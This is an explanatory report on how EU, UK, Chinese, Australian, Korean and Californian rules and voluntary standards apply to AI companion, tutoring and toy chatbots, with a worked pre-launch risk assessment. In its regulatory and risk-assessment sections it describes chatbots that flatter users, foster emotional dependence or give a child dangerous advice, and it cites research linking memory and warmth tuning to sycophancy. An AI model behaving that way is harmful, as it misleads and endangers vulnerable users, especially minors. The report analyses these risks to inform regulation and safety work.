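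The bans also cover systems that were already on the market, as the law firm Cooley notes. They are narrower for deployers, applying only to those who use a system to make the prohibited depictions. A teenager who does this at home is not a deployer, so his conduct is left to criminal law. Because the bans concern depictions, they do not cover a companion character that exchanges erotic messages with a 14-year-old.

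### Classifying four products

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They are not binding and have no set date for adoption, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* considers them the best available indication of how authorities will apply the rules. A firm can classify its product by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the product do anything that Article 5 bans?
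2. Is the AI itself a regulated product, or a part of one that matters for safety, and does the law on that product require an outside assessment?
3. Is its intended purpose listed in Annex III?
4. Does it talk to people or generate content?

If the answer to the second or third question is yes, the product is generally high-risk. The intended purpose is what the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so the way a product is marketed can affect whether it is high-risk.

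#### The companion app

Pip is legal as long as it doesn't manipulate its users in ways that seriously harm them. It is not a regulated product, though it could become a medical device if the operator advertised it as a treatment for depression. Companionship is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so only the Act's transparency duties in Article 50 and its general duty on AI literacy apply.

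Pip would become a high-risk system in December 2027 if it started guessing users' moods from their tone of voice. Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. Guessing moods from typed words does not count as emotion recognition, even though the words may reveal more.

#### The homework tutor that grades pupils

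Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes because they can affect the course of someone's education and their ability to earn a living, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. The tutor's classification therefore depends on what its grades are for. It is high-risk if a school enters them in a pupil's record, but probably not if a parent buys the app and the child gets marks for practising fractions. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft excludes learning that leads to no accreditation, such as lessons on a language app.

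The rules are harder to apply when a teacher looks at the app's scores before writing a report. The maker might rely on an exception for systems that do not materially influence a decision. However, the exception never covers a system that profiles people, and a tutoring app that tracks each child's weaknesses arguably profiles them. A maker that uses the exception must also document its reasoning and register the product in an EU database.

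DLA Piper (2026) warns providers of general-purpose AI that if they market a product for high-risk uses, a disclaimer in their terms of service may not keep it from being classified as high-risk. Much the same would apply to an AI tutor whose maker advertises it to schools as a way to reduce marking.

A version of the tutor that also analyses pupils' faces through a webcam to detect boredom has been illegal in schools since February 2025, and would be classed as high-risk at home.

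#### The talking toy

EU toy law is among the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. The AI must itself be a regulated product or a "safety component" of one, and the toy must be of a kind that requires an outside assessment.

A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The Omnibus clarifies that AI used only for convenience or to assist the user does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives a toy's music recommendations as an example of a feature that is not a safety component.

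By contrast, a toy chatbot that told a four-year-old how to light matches would fail in a way that endangers the child, since the Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures. The Commission also counts psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ordinary activities. The maker could argue that its filters make the answer about matches only a theoretical possibility, which would not count, but it would need good test results to support that.

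Toy law lets some makers assess their own products if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In the Commission's view, self-assessment does not take a toy out of the high-risk tier. Under the Omnibus, makers can self-assess only if they also follow recognised standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Most of those standards are still missing, so many makers would need an outside assessor if the duties began today. A toy that holds open-ended conversations with young children is therefore likely to count as high-risk from August 2028.

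Parliament had wanted to move toys and other regulated products out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and leave them to the laws for each sector. The Council of the EU (2026) objected that this would largely exempt those products for the foreseeable future, and in the end only machinery was moved out of the direct rules.

#### The shop's chatbot

A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and returns only has to meet Article 50. The shop needs to tell customers clearly that they are talking to an AI, and its supplier may already have built in a notice. The chatbot becomes high-risk if the shop uses it to judge whether a customer can have credit, because Annex III covers creditworthiness. A phone version that detects anger in a caller's voice would also be high-risk, because it recognises emotions.

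### What a high-risk provider must have in place

From the dates in the timetable, the provider of a high-risk system needs:

- a risk management process that runs for as long as the product is in use and considers the effects on under-18s
- suitable data for training and testing, with checks for bias
- technical documentation, for which smaller firms may use a simplified form
- automatic logs of the system's operation
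- instructions that tell deployers what the system can and cannot do
- a way for people to oversee the system and step in
- adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- a quality management system
- a conformity assessment before launch, followed by a signed declaration and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements
- registration in the EU database, for most of the uses in Annex III
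- monitoring after launch, and correction of any faults
- a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities

The grading tutor's provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to do it.

### Should companion apps be high-risk?

The Commission first drafted Annex III in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it mainly lists decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a school place or a loan. A companion app makes no such decisions, and its harms come from the conversation itself, often over many weeks. Classification depends on intended use, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes, and a companion app's intended use is companionship.

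A teddy bear that chats with a nine-year-old will probably be classed as high-risk, but a phone app that uses the same model to talk to the same child will not. It is hard to see why psychological harm should matter less in the app than in the toy. The European Parliament showed some support for stricter rules in a non-binding resolution of November 2025, which called for an EU minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media.

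There are also good reasons not to put every companion app in the tier. Many of its duties suit systems that make decisions. Human oversight makes sense when an official can overrule a credit score, but in a private chat it could mean employees reading intimate conversations. A definition broad enough to cover every substitute for a companion app would also include general assistants, as several American states have found. An eight-person firm would also face a lot of paperwork, some of it barely related to whether users become dependent.

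The Act's ban on harmful manipulation is a weak safeguard against dependence, because an authority would have to show that a technique distorted users' behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Of the high-risk duties, risk management would probably help users most, since it would force an operator to look for signs of dependence and decide how to respond. The EU could require risk management and a crisis protocol without imposing the other high-risk duties, but it would need new legislation. The Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own, but only within the areas already listed there, and companionship isn't one of them.

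### Data protection and product safety

For Pip, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably matters more day to day than the AI Act. The operator needs a legal basis for using personal data, and generally needs explicit consent for data about health or sex life, which users of a companion app often volunteer. Users can ask to see their data and have it deleted. A parent must consent for users below a certain age, which each country sets between 13 and 16. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the operator must assess that risk before the processing starts.

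The Omnibus now allows providers of ordinary AI systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct harmful bias, but only when other data won't work and under strict safeguards.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific law covers the risk. The AI Act treats it as a safety net for products outside the high-risk tier. The regulation clearly applies to a physical gadget with a chatbot inside, but it is less clear whether it applies to an app with no hardware.

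### China, Australia, the UK and South Korea

Other countries began by regulating different harms. The Chinese and British rules were still changing in early 2026, so an operator should check which rules are in force before launching in either country.

China has concentrated on emotional dependence. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, a provider would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user explicitly talked about suicide. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. These rules would address the gap in the EU's list, but they would also require companies to monitor their users' feelings, which is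 a serious intrusion.

Australia regulates what children can see. Industry codes registered under its Online Safety Act have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. A service that can produce sexually explicit material or content promoting self-harm must keep children from seeing such content, if necessary by checking ages. The codes do much less about an app that is never explicit but encourages a child to depend on it.

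The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 was designed for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act also covers chatbots that users create and share with one another, chatbots that search the web, and chatbots that can generate pornography. A private companion like Pip could fall outside all three groups. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would still not cover users' dependence on a chatbot, because encouraging a user to keep chatting is not illegal.

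South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the law closest to the EU's AI Act. Providers must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label its output. Heavier duties apply to "high-impact" uses, which include evaluating school pupils, so a tutoring app that grades pupils could face heavier duties in both South Korea and the EU. A companion app would mostly have to disclose and label, as in the EU. The South Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

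## What do voluntary standards ask for, and what does a certificate show?

Laws usually require a result and leave the firm to find a method. Many firms look for one in a voluntary standard or framework. Some of these cover how a company works, such as who is responsible for what, which records it keeps and how it notices mistakes. Others cover what the product does when somebody uses it. Customers easily confuse the two because the badges look much the same on a website.

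Suppose Pip's website promises, "We protect young users." A management-system standard would require the firm to put someone in charge of that promise, work out what could break it and check regularly whether the precautions work. But a firm can have excellent procedures and still sell an app that repeatedly prompts a 14-year-old to stay up and chat. A product standard would instead require Pip itself to behave in certain ways with a 14-year-old user.

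### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It was the first international management-system standard for AI, and any organisation can use it, from a bank to a firm of eight. It works as a cycle, usually called plan-do-check-act. For Pip's promise, the cycle might go like this:

1. Plan: the firm writes a policy on young users, sets a goal (say, that nobody under 18 receives sexual content) and assesses what could go wrong.
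2. Do: it gives someone the time and training to run the filters and age checks, and keeps records of the work.
3. Check: it monitors the results, audits itself and puts the findings in front of its managers.
4. Act: when a filter fails, it finds out why, fixes the cause and changes the plan.

The standard's clauses follow roughly this order, from planning through operation and performance evaluation to improvement, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh's *Information technology*. A firm has to keep repeating these steps. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* notes that certification requires a plan for detecting new risks as they emerge, such as teenagers starting to use Pip as a counsellor.

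The planning step includes a risk assessment and an impact assessment, a combination that Hyperproof, a compliance software firm, calls unique to this standard. The risk assessment covers what could stop the firm from meeting its goals for AI, and the impact assessment covers what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. The impact assessment matters more for Pip, because a user's growing dependence may never threaten the firm's goals and may even increase its revenue.

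Annex A of the standard then offers 38 controls, specific measures such as reporting channels or record-keeping. They fall under nine objectives: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. None of these headings mentions children or self-harm, so those subjects are covered only if the firm includes them in its own assessments.

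A firm doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. As Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 Controls* explains, it decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares its choice with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any relevant ones. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists every control and why the firm included it or left it out. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* points out that a control can be critical for a lender that scores credit applications but out of scope for a team that only uses AI to search its own documents. Pip's firm trains no model, so it might leave out some controls on training data, but it would struggle to justify leaving out the ones on suppliers, because it rents the model that writes every reply.

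ISO does not issue certificates. A firm that wants one hires a separate certification body, whose auditors work in two stages. In Stage 1 they mostly read the firm's documents. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List* describes the statement of applicability as one of the first they review. In Stage 2 they look for evidence that the firm works as its documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*.

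### How a certified firm can still sell a harmful product

The simplest way is through the scope. A firm decides which of its activities the management system covers, and the certificate applies only to those. If Pip's firm also sold a customer-service bot, it could certify its work on the bot and leave out the companion app. The certificate would state this, but a parent looking at a badge on a web page would not know.

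Even with the right scope, the firm largely sets its own targets. Pip's firm might decide, for example, that the app must offer a helpline in 90% of its test conversations about suicide. If the firm ran the test every month, reached 91% and filed the results, an auditor would find a goal, a procedure and records that match. But Pip would still fail to offer a helpline in about one in eleven conversations like those in the test, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a rate above 90%.

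The firm also chooses what to measure, and it may test only single replies, which won't reveal dependence. A good auditor may ask why the impact assessment doesn't mention dependence, but auditors are there to judge the management system, and few are experts in adolescent psychology.

Surveillance audits happen once a year, but a supplier can change the model overnight. A certified firm should have a procedure for handling such changes, and a firm that follows it will catch some problems that a less organised competitor would miss. If something goes wrong, the firm should also be able to establish who approved what, and it must look for the cause.

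A certificate is reasonable evidence that a firm has a working way of noticing and correcting its mistakes, but weak evidence of how Pip will respond to a distressed 14-year-old. A school or corporate customer that wants to know more should ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability and, above all, the latest test results with the threshold the firm set before testing.

### The NIST framework

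NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers many of the same topics without an audit. It is designed for organisations of every size and sector and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing, which continues throughout, means deciding who is responsible for risk and how the firm makes decisions about it. The other three apply to a particular system. For Pip's promise, the firm would map the risks by asking who uses the app and how it could hurt them, measure them with tests and user data, and manage them by deciding what to fix first.

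The framework also lists the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, including safety, reliability, security, transparency and fairness. These are qualities of a product, so the framework covers products as well as management. But it has no pass mark, so a firm that advertises itself as "aligned with NIST" may have done extensive work or very little.

For a chatbot, the more useful document is the generative AI profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. This profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks and suggests actions for dealing with them. Several of the risks matter directly to Pip:

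- Dangerous content includes recommendations to carry out self-harm.
- "Human-AI configuration", an unhelpful name, covers over-reliance on a system, treating it as human and "emotional entanglement" with it.
- Abusive content includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.
- The risk about the value chain includes poor vetting of suppliers.

This list is a reasonable starting point for a small firm, and it includes the emotional risk that Singapore's testing kit leaves out. The suggested actions suit a companion app less well. NIST says they mainly address governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release and disclosing incidents, the four subjects that the profile's working group focused on. A firm will need to look elsewhere for detailed advice on emotional entanglement. The profile also describes the science of measuring AI safety as generally immature, which helps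 explain why NIST sets no thresholds.

NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, but version 1.0 remains current as of early December 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the framework's main page, NIST also released a concept note for a new profile in April 2026, but the profile is for operators of critical infrastructure.

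The deletions would matter most to a firm that uses the framework to think about bias or false news. They don't concern self-harm or emotional dependence, so Pip's operator has little reason to wait for the new version.

### England's standards for AI in schools

England's Department for Education has taken a much more direct approach, publishing product safety "expectations" in January 2025 and a stricter version, now called standards, on 19 January 2026. More than 1,000 pupils took part in school discussions during the revision, according to the presentation *Generative AI in Education* (2026). The update added four subjects: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

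The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) is written for suppliers to schools and colleges, and most of it describes what a pupil should or shouldn't see on screen. Users should be "effectively and reliably prevented from generating or accessing harmful or inappropriate content". The filter has to keep working throughout a long conversation and handle images, other languages and common misspellings. To support learning, a product should "only show a full solution after a genuine learner attempt". To protect emotional development, it should "avoid attempting to cultivate personal relationships with users", whereas companion apps are designed to cultivate them.

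If Pip's firm wanted to sell a study version to English schools, it would have to rebuild much of the product.

| What the standards expect | What would change in Pip |
|---|---|
| No names, avatars or phrases like "I think", except in short, clearly framed role play | Pip loses its name, its face and its way of talking |
| Nothing that artificially prolongs use | The instruction to keep the conversation going has to go |
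| Time limits that a pupil can't bypass | The session locks until a teacher or administrator resets it |
| Memory only for learning or for required monitoring | Pip stops bringing up a pupil's family troubles |
| No flattery, guilt or social pressure | Praise for a poor essay counts as manipulation |
| Alerts to the school's safeguarding lead about distress or dependence | The firm must confirm a contact at each school before switching Pip on |

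With these standards, a teacher can spend ten minutes posing as a pupil to check a company's claim that it protects young users. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework gives an outsider a test this easy. The standards also include some duties for the company, such as a risk assessment, a complaints procedure, child-safety training for technical staff and a published crisis protocol. Standards for product behaviour still need some of these duties because a ten-minute trial won't find rare failures.

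The standards are still vague in important places. The department doesn't say how often a filter may fail and still count as reliable, or how much testing is "sufficient". In a mental health crisis, the product's language should be supportive but "non-validating", which presumably means it should comfort a pupil without agreeing that life is hopeless. A developer could easily misread "non-validating" as an instruction to be cold. The department is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, as AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* describes.

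Some of the expectations could also backfire. The department treats pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a pupil is letting the AI do the thinking, but pupils who draft in a word processor also paste their answers. It also expects the product to report each pupil's level of personal and emotional engagement to teachers, without directly revealing what the pupil wrote. This might bring help to a lonely child sooner, but it might also teach children that the school is using software to monitor their feelings, and some would then take their troubles to an app that reports to nobody. To limit the intrusion, the department tells suppliers to store as little data as possible and restrict who sees it. It also says it may change the lists on emotional and cognitive development as evidence arrives.

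The standards are guidance, although in a parliamentary answer, *Schools*, education minister Bailey (2026) said they set out safeguards that developers "must meet". They refer to laws that do bind suppliers, such as data protection law, but their own expectations depend mainly on schools refusing to buy products that ignore them. Several of these expectations resemble New York's legally binding bans on flattery and simulated relationships, but a firm that ignores them in England may only lose a sale. The standards cover products in educational settings, so they don't apply to the same app when a parent buys it for use at home.

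Suppliers can also declare that they comply. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department on developing the standards, so they should understand them well, but they are not neutral judges of their own product. The standards on filtering, monitoring, mental health and emotional development also apply only to products that pupils use, and Teachmate's platform is for teachers. Oak National Academy, which offers AI tools for planning lessons, says its tools exceed the standards (Urquhart, *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*). These declarations may well be accurate, but a school that wants to rely on one should ask for the test results behind it and try the product itself.

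### Does ISO/IEC 42001 prove compliance with the EU's AI Act?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not establish compliance with the EU AI Act, although many firms have heard that it does or soon will. In 2024 it was reasonable to guess that it soon would. Muy (2024), in *The EU AI Act and SMB Compliance*, told small businesses that the EU was likely to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a "harmonised standard", though he added that this was not guaranteed. Muy is the security chief of a company that sells compliance software, and such vendors have a commercial interest in firms believing that one certificate will cover many requirements.

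A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. A firm may comply in some other way, but then it has to show for itself that it meets those requirements.

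The European bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote their own quality management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that quality in this standard means compliance. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, lets a firm set many of its own aims. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

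The legal effect of EN 18286 is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's claim, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything". Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17, which requires high-risk providers to have a quality management system. It doesn't cover the Act's separate requirements on data, human oversight or accuracy. EN 18286 is also a standard for organisations, so a provider could follow it and still have a product that fails those requirements.

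For the firms in this account, the position is as follows:

- Pip isn't high-risk, so Article 17 doesn't apply to it. Neither standard gives its operator a presumption that it has met the duty to tell users they are talking to an AI.
- The maker of a tutor that grades pupils for school records will need a quality management system by December 2027, and following EN 18286 is the safest way to show that it has one.
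- If that maker already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can probably reuse much of the work on roles, records and internal audits. It still has to check every requirement of Article 17 separately.

The other European standards are further behind. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for comment in May 2026, and standards on cybersecurity and logging are also due. If they aren't ready when the high-risk duties start, a small firm will have to interpret parts of the law for itself, then revise its work when the standards appear.

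A harmonised standard can settle in practice what a law requires, so it matters who writes it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards-making, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. But outsiders find it hard to follow the committees' work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

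### Certifying the product itself

A parent would probably prefer a certificate for the app to one for the company. Product certificates are routine for physical goods. A laboratory tests a sample kettle, and the result holds for later kettles from the same production line because they are similar enough to the sample.

The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the conformity assessment. A talking toy will probably need one from August 2028, but Pip will not. The assessment will show more about the toy than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could, because it checks the toy's AI system against the Act's requirements.

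An app like Pip is also harder to certify than a kettle because its replies vary, and both its operator and its supplier can change how it behaves at any time. A certificate issued in March may not describe the app as it works in June. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and under the English standards, suppliers should test each new version or model before release. A useful certificate for a companion app would similarly need to name the version and the age group, state which tests the app passed and at what threshold, and lapse when the model changes. For a firm of eight that updates its app every fortnight, the cost of repeating those tests would probably matter more than the price of the first certificate.

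## How does a firm assess risks before launch?

In a risk assessment, a firm documents what harms its product could cause, how likely and severe they are, and what it will do about them. Two guides from ISO and IEC describe how to do this for AI, and a firm of any size can use either.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management guideline. The firm sets its scope and criteria, identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, then monitors the results and keeps records. For AI, the guide adds advice to consult people outside the firm and to repeat the process often, because the systems, customers' expectations and the law keep changing.

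ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is a guide to impact assessments. Its final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), includes a template and a list of changes that should prompt a reassessment.

ISO 31000 uses "risk" to mean any deviation from the organisation's objectives, good or bad, while safety standards use it only for possible harm. ISO/IEC 23894 warns that this difference confuses people. A small firm can avoid the confusion by writing at the top of its assessment that risk means harm to people.

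### Describing the app and its misuse

A hypothetical five-person firm runs Natter, a conversation app with 20,000 weekly users. The app uses a rented model and admits only adults. The firm wants to launch a version that remembers earlier chats, and is considering whether to admit teenagers.

The firm starts by writing down what Natter is for, who uses it, what it stores and which parts come from suppliers. Then it lists foreseeable misuse, such as asking about medication or treating Natter as a therapist. The list should cover misuse by a 14-year-old who lies about her age. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 ties foreseeable misuse to the predictable behaviour of "intended users", which would exclude her if read strictly, but a note to the definition mentions children.

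### Listing the hazards

An easy way to find hazards is to go through the product step by step and ask "what if?" For example, what if the user is drunk, the filter is down for an hour, or Natter remembers a user's dead husband and mentions him on the couple's anniversary?

Published lists of risks help prompt more questions. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists risk sources that include the level of automation, a lack of transparency and problems in the system's life cycle. These are so general that a firm could discuss all of them without thinking of loneliness. NIST's generative AI profile is closer to Natter's problems.

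The EU's AI Act works poorly as a list of hazards. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 separate duties and finds that most concern processes and paperwork, while only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI.

### How likely, and how bad?

Natter's firm can use a published estimate for its worst hazard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate holds for Natter, it would have about 30 such users a week (0.0015 × 20,000).

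That is a rough guide. OpenAI called the estimate initial and warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figure considerably. Natter's rate may also differ from ChatGPT's, because many people use ChatGPT only for practical tasks such as spreadsheets, and people who seek out an app for conversation may be lonelier. The true number for Natter could be 10 a week or 90, but either way the firm has to expect suicidal users every week.

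The same OpenAI estimates imply about 30 weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment and 14 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people will be in more than one group.

The firm then scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, and multiplies the two scores. In an example scale from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1% and 5 means a chance above 90%. This likelihood scale works badly for a consumer app. Among 20,000 users, most of the hazards on the list are almost certain to happen to somebody within a year, so nearly every hazard would score 5 for likelihood.

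Natter's firm scores by frequency instead. A 1 means less than once a year, 2 at least once a year, 3 at least once a month, 4 at least once a week and 5 every day. Severity runs from 1 for annoyance to 5 for a death. The scores below are invented and are based on the assumption that 2,000 of the 20,000 users would be aged 13 to 17 if the firm admitted that age group.

| Hazard | Adults only | With minors | Main control |
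|---|---|---|---|
| Natter responds badly to a suicidal user | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 | Separate crisis detector and a fixed helpline message |
| A user becomes dependent on Natter | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | No notifications, break reminders, limits on memory |
| A minor receives sexual content | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5 × 4 = 20 | Age check and output filter |
| Outsiders obtain private chats | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Encryption and early deletion |

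This is a risk register, and in practice each line would also name the person responsible for that risk. The first score assumes that Natter currently responds properly to nine in ten suicidal users, which leaves three failures a week.

Admitting minors moves sexual content from third place to joint first, because children could now encounter it daily rather than only when one got past the age check. Dependence gets a higher severity score because the firm judges that it does more damage to someone who is still learning how friendships work. The suicide score stays at 20. Its severity was already at the top of the scale, so the register cannot show that the potential harm has increased there too.

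### Choosing controls and judging what remains

The best control removes the hazard. If Natter never sends notifications, nobody has to check whether they are manipulative. If the firm can't remove the hazard, it looks for a control that still works when the model fails. For example, a separate detector can scan each message and, when needed, make the app display a helpline, whatever Natter's character was about to say.

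Detectors also flag some people by mistake. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If, in a week, Natter's detector flags 1% of the users who are not at risk, about 200 people will see the helpline unnecessarily, along with about 30 who may need it. That is tolerable for a short message, but it would be a bad basis for phoning relatives or having staff read the chats, since most of the people affected would not be at risk.

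If the detector cut the failure rate from one in ten to one in fifty, Natter would mishandle about 31 cases a year instead of 156. The likelihood score would drop from 4 to 3, and the total from 20 to 15.

### Deciding whether to launch

The firm should set its launch threshold before it sees the risk scores. Suppose it decided not to launch Natter with any remaining risk at 16 or above. The adults-only version passes. If the firm admitted minors, a good filter might lower the risk from sexual content to 12, but the risk of dependence would stay at 16 because the firm has no evidence yet that its controls prevent dependence. The firm therefore keeps Natter adults-only for now.

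The rule also permits 31 badly handled crises a year, and no grid can determine whether that is acceptable. One argument for launching is that these users would be in distress anyway, and without Natter some would turn to a worse chatbot or to nobody. The argument is fair, but a firm that wants to launch has a motive to accept it, and it doesn't justify skipping a cheap control that would reduce the 31 further. The founders should record who made the decision, what else they considered and why they added no further controls.

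### What SB 1119 requires in the assessment

Under Adam's Law, California's SB 1119, operators that admit children must complete an assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to the text on GovBuddy, the assessment must contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm"
- a high-level description of how the operator evaluated those harms
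- citations to the public benchmarks and research it consulted
- a description of any evaluations that don't rely on public benchmarks, or a justification for having used only public ones
- a description of any child safety organisations, experts or researchers that helped it develop new methods

The operator must also take reasonable measures against each risk it identifies, and document those measures. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment made for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar.

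The covered harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. Natter's register has no line for discrimination or financial harm, so the firm would need to add both. Psychological harm counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". But the child at greatest risk from a companion app may already be depressed, and operators may argue that the test leaves her out.

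The statute doesn't require operators to estimate how likely each risk is. An earlier version did, and also required them to consider how risks differ by age and stage of development, as a June 2026 California Legislature committee analysis shows. The final text mainly requires evidence of evaluation. An operator could comply without ranking its risks, but it would then find it hard to explain the order in which it dealt with them.

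### When does the firm have to start again?

SB 1119 defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance". It is unclear whether the requirement of a material change applies to all three or only to other updates. If it applies only to other updates, a release that just corrects a spelling mistake would need a new assessment. Applying it to all three makes more sense, but the Act doesn't define "material".

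In *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, Brinsa (2026) suggests that a new model, a memory upgrade or tuning that makes the bot warmer could each require a new assessment. A new model is the clearest case, since it can change every reply.

There is evidence that adding memory to a chatbot can weaken its safeguards. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared chatbots with and without memories of the user. In most categories of harm, those with memories complied with harmful requests more often, even when the memories were innocent. Detailed memories weakened safeguards more than abstract ones, so Natter's firm might store short summaries instead of whole conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not in every model.

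A small firm might make its app's tone warmer in an afternoon, but the change can affect more than style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making the training replies warmer said to keep every fact unchanged. A line in the system prompt asking Natter to be kinder may have a smaller effect than training, but the firm can't know without testing it.

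The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 suggests reassessing when the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance or the law changes, and finishing the reassessment before making the change. It also allows a short screening assessment to decide whether a full one is necessary. Natter's firm could list the changes that always trigger a full assessment, such as a new model, new memory or a new age group, and use a one-page screening for everything else. A regulator might still disagree with the list, but the firm would have applied the same rule each time.

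### How well do assessments predict harm?

Hospitals have used similar methods for years, and researchers have compared the results with later failures or other records. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two teams that mapped the use of two antibiotics and listed possible failures. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, but had missed omitted doses, the most common type. Their scores for likelihood and severity also bore little relation to those of the reported incidents and were generally higher. Underreporting by staff may explain some of the mismatch.

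A radiotherapy centre did slightly better, but its risk assessment still missed 13 of 38 incidents, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*.

The method also affects what a team finds. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on the same clinic, held with different but similar staff. A two-hour session of "what if" questions produced 61 risks, and a more formal six-hour session produced 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the problems that earlier investigations had found. The researchers advise combining several methods.

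These results support assessing risks before launch, since a firm can foresee more than half of the failures. They also show that a finished register is no evidence that every risk is on it. A chatbot firm will probably miss more than a hospital does, because its product is newer and it has fewer past incidents to learn from. After launch, the firm should check complaints and failures against the register and revise it if anything is missing.

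### What is wrong with the grid?

Multiplying the scores is mathematically dubious because a severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods.

Natter's register has several of these faults. The crisis detector prevented four in five failures but lowered the score by only a quarter. The leak of private chats scored lowest because it is expected less than once a year, but a single leak could expose all 20,000 users. With minors admitted, a mishandled suicidal crisis and sexual content both score 20, though few people would consider them equally serious.

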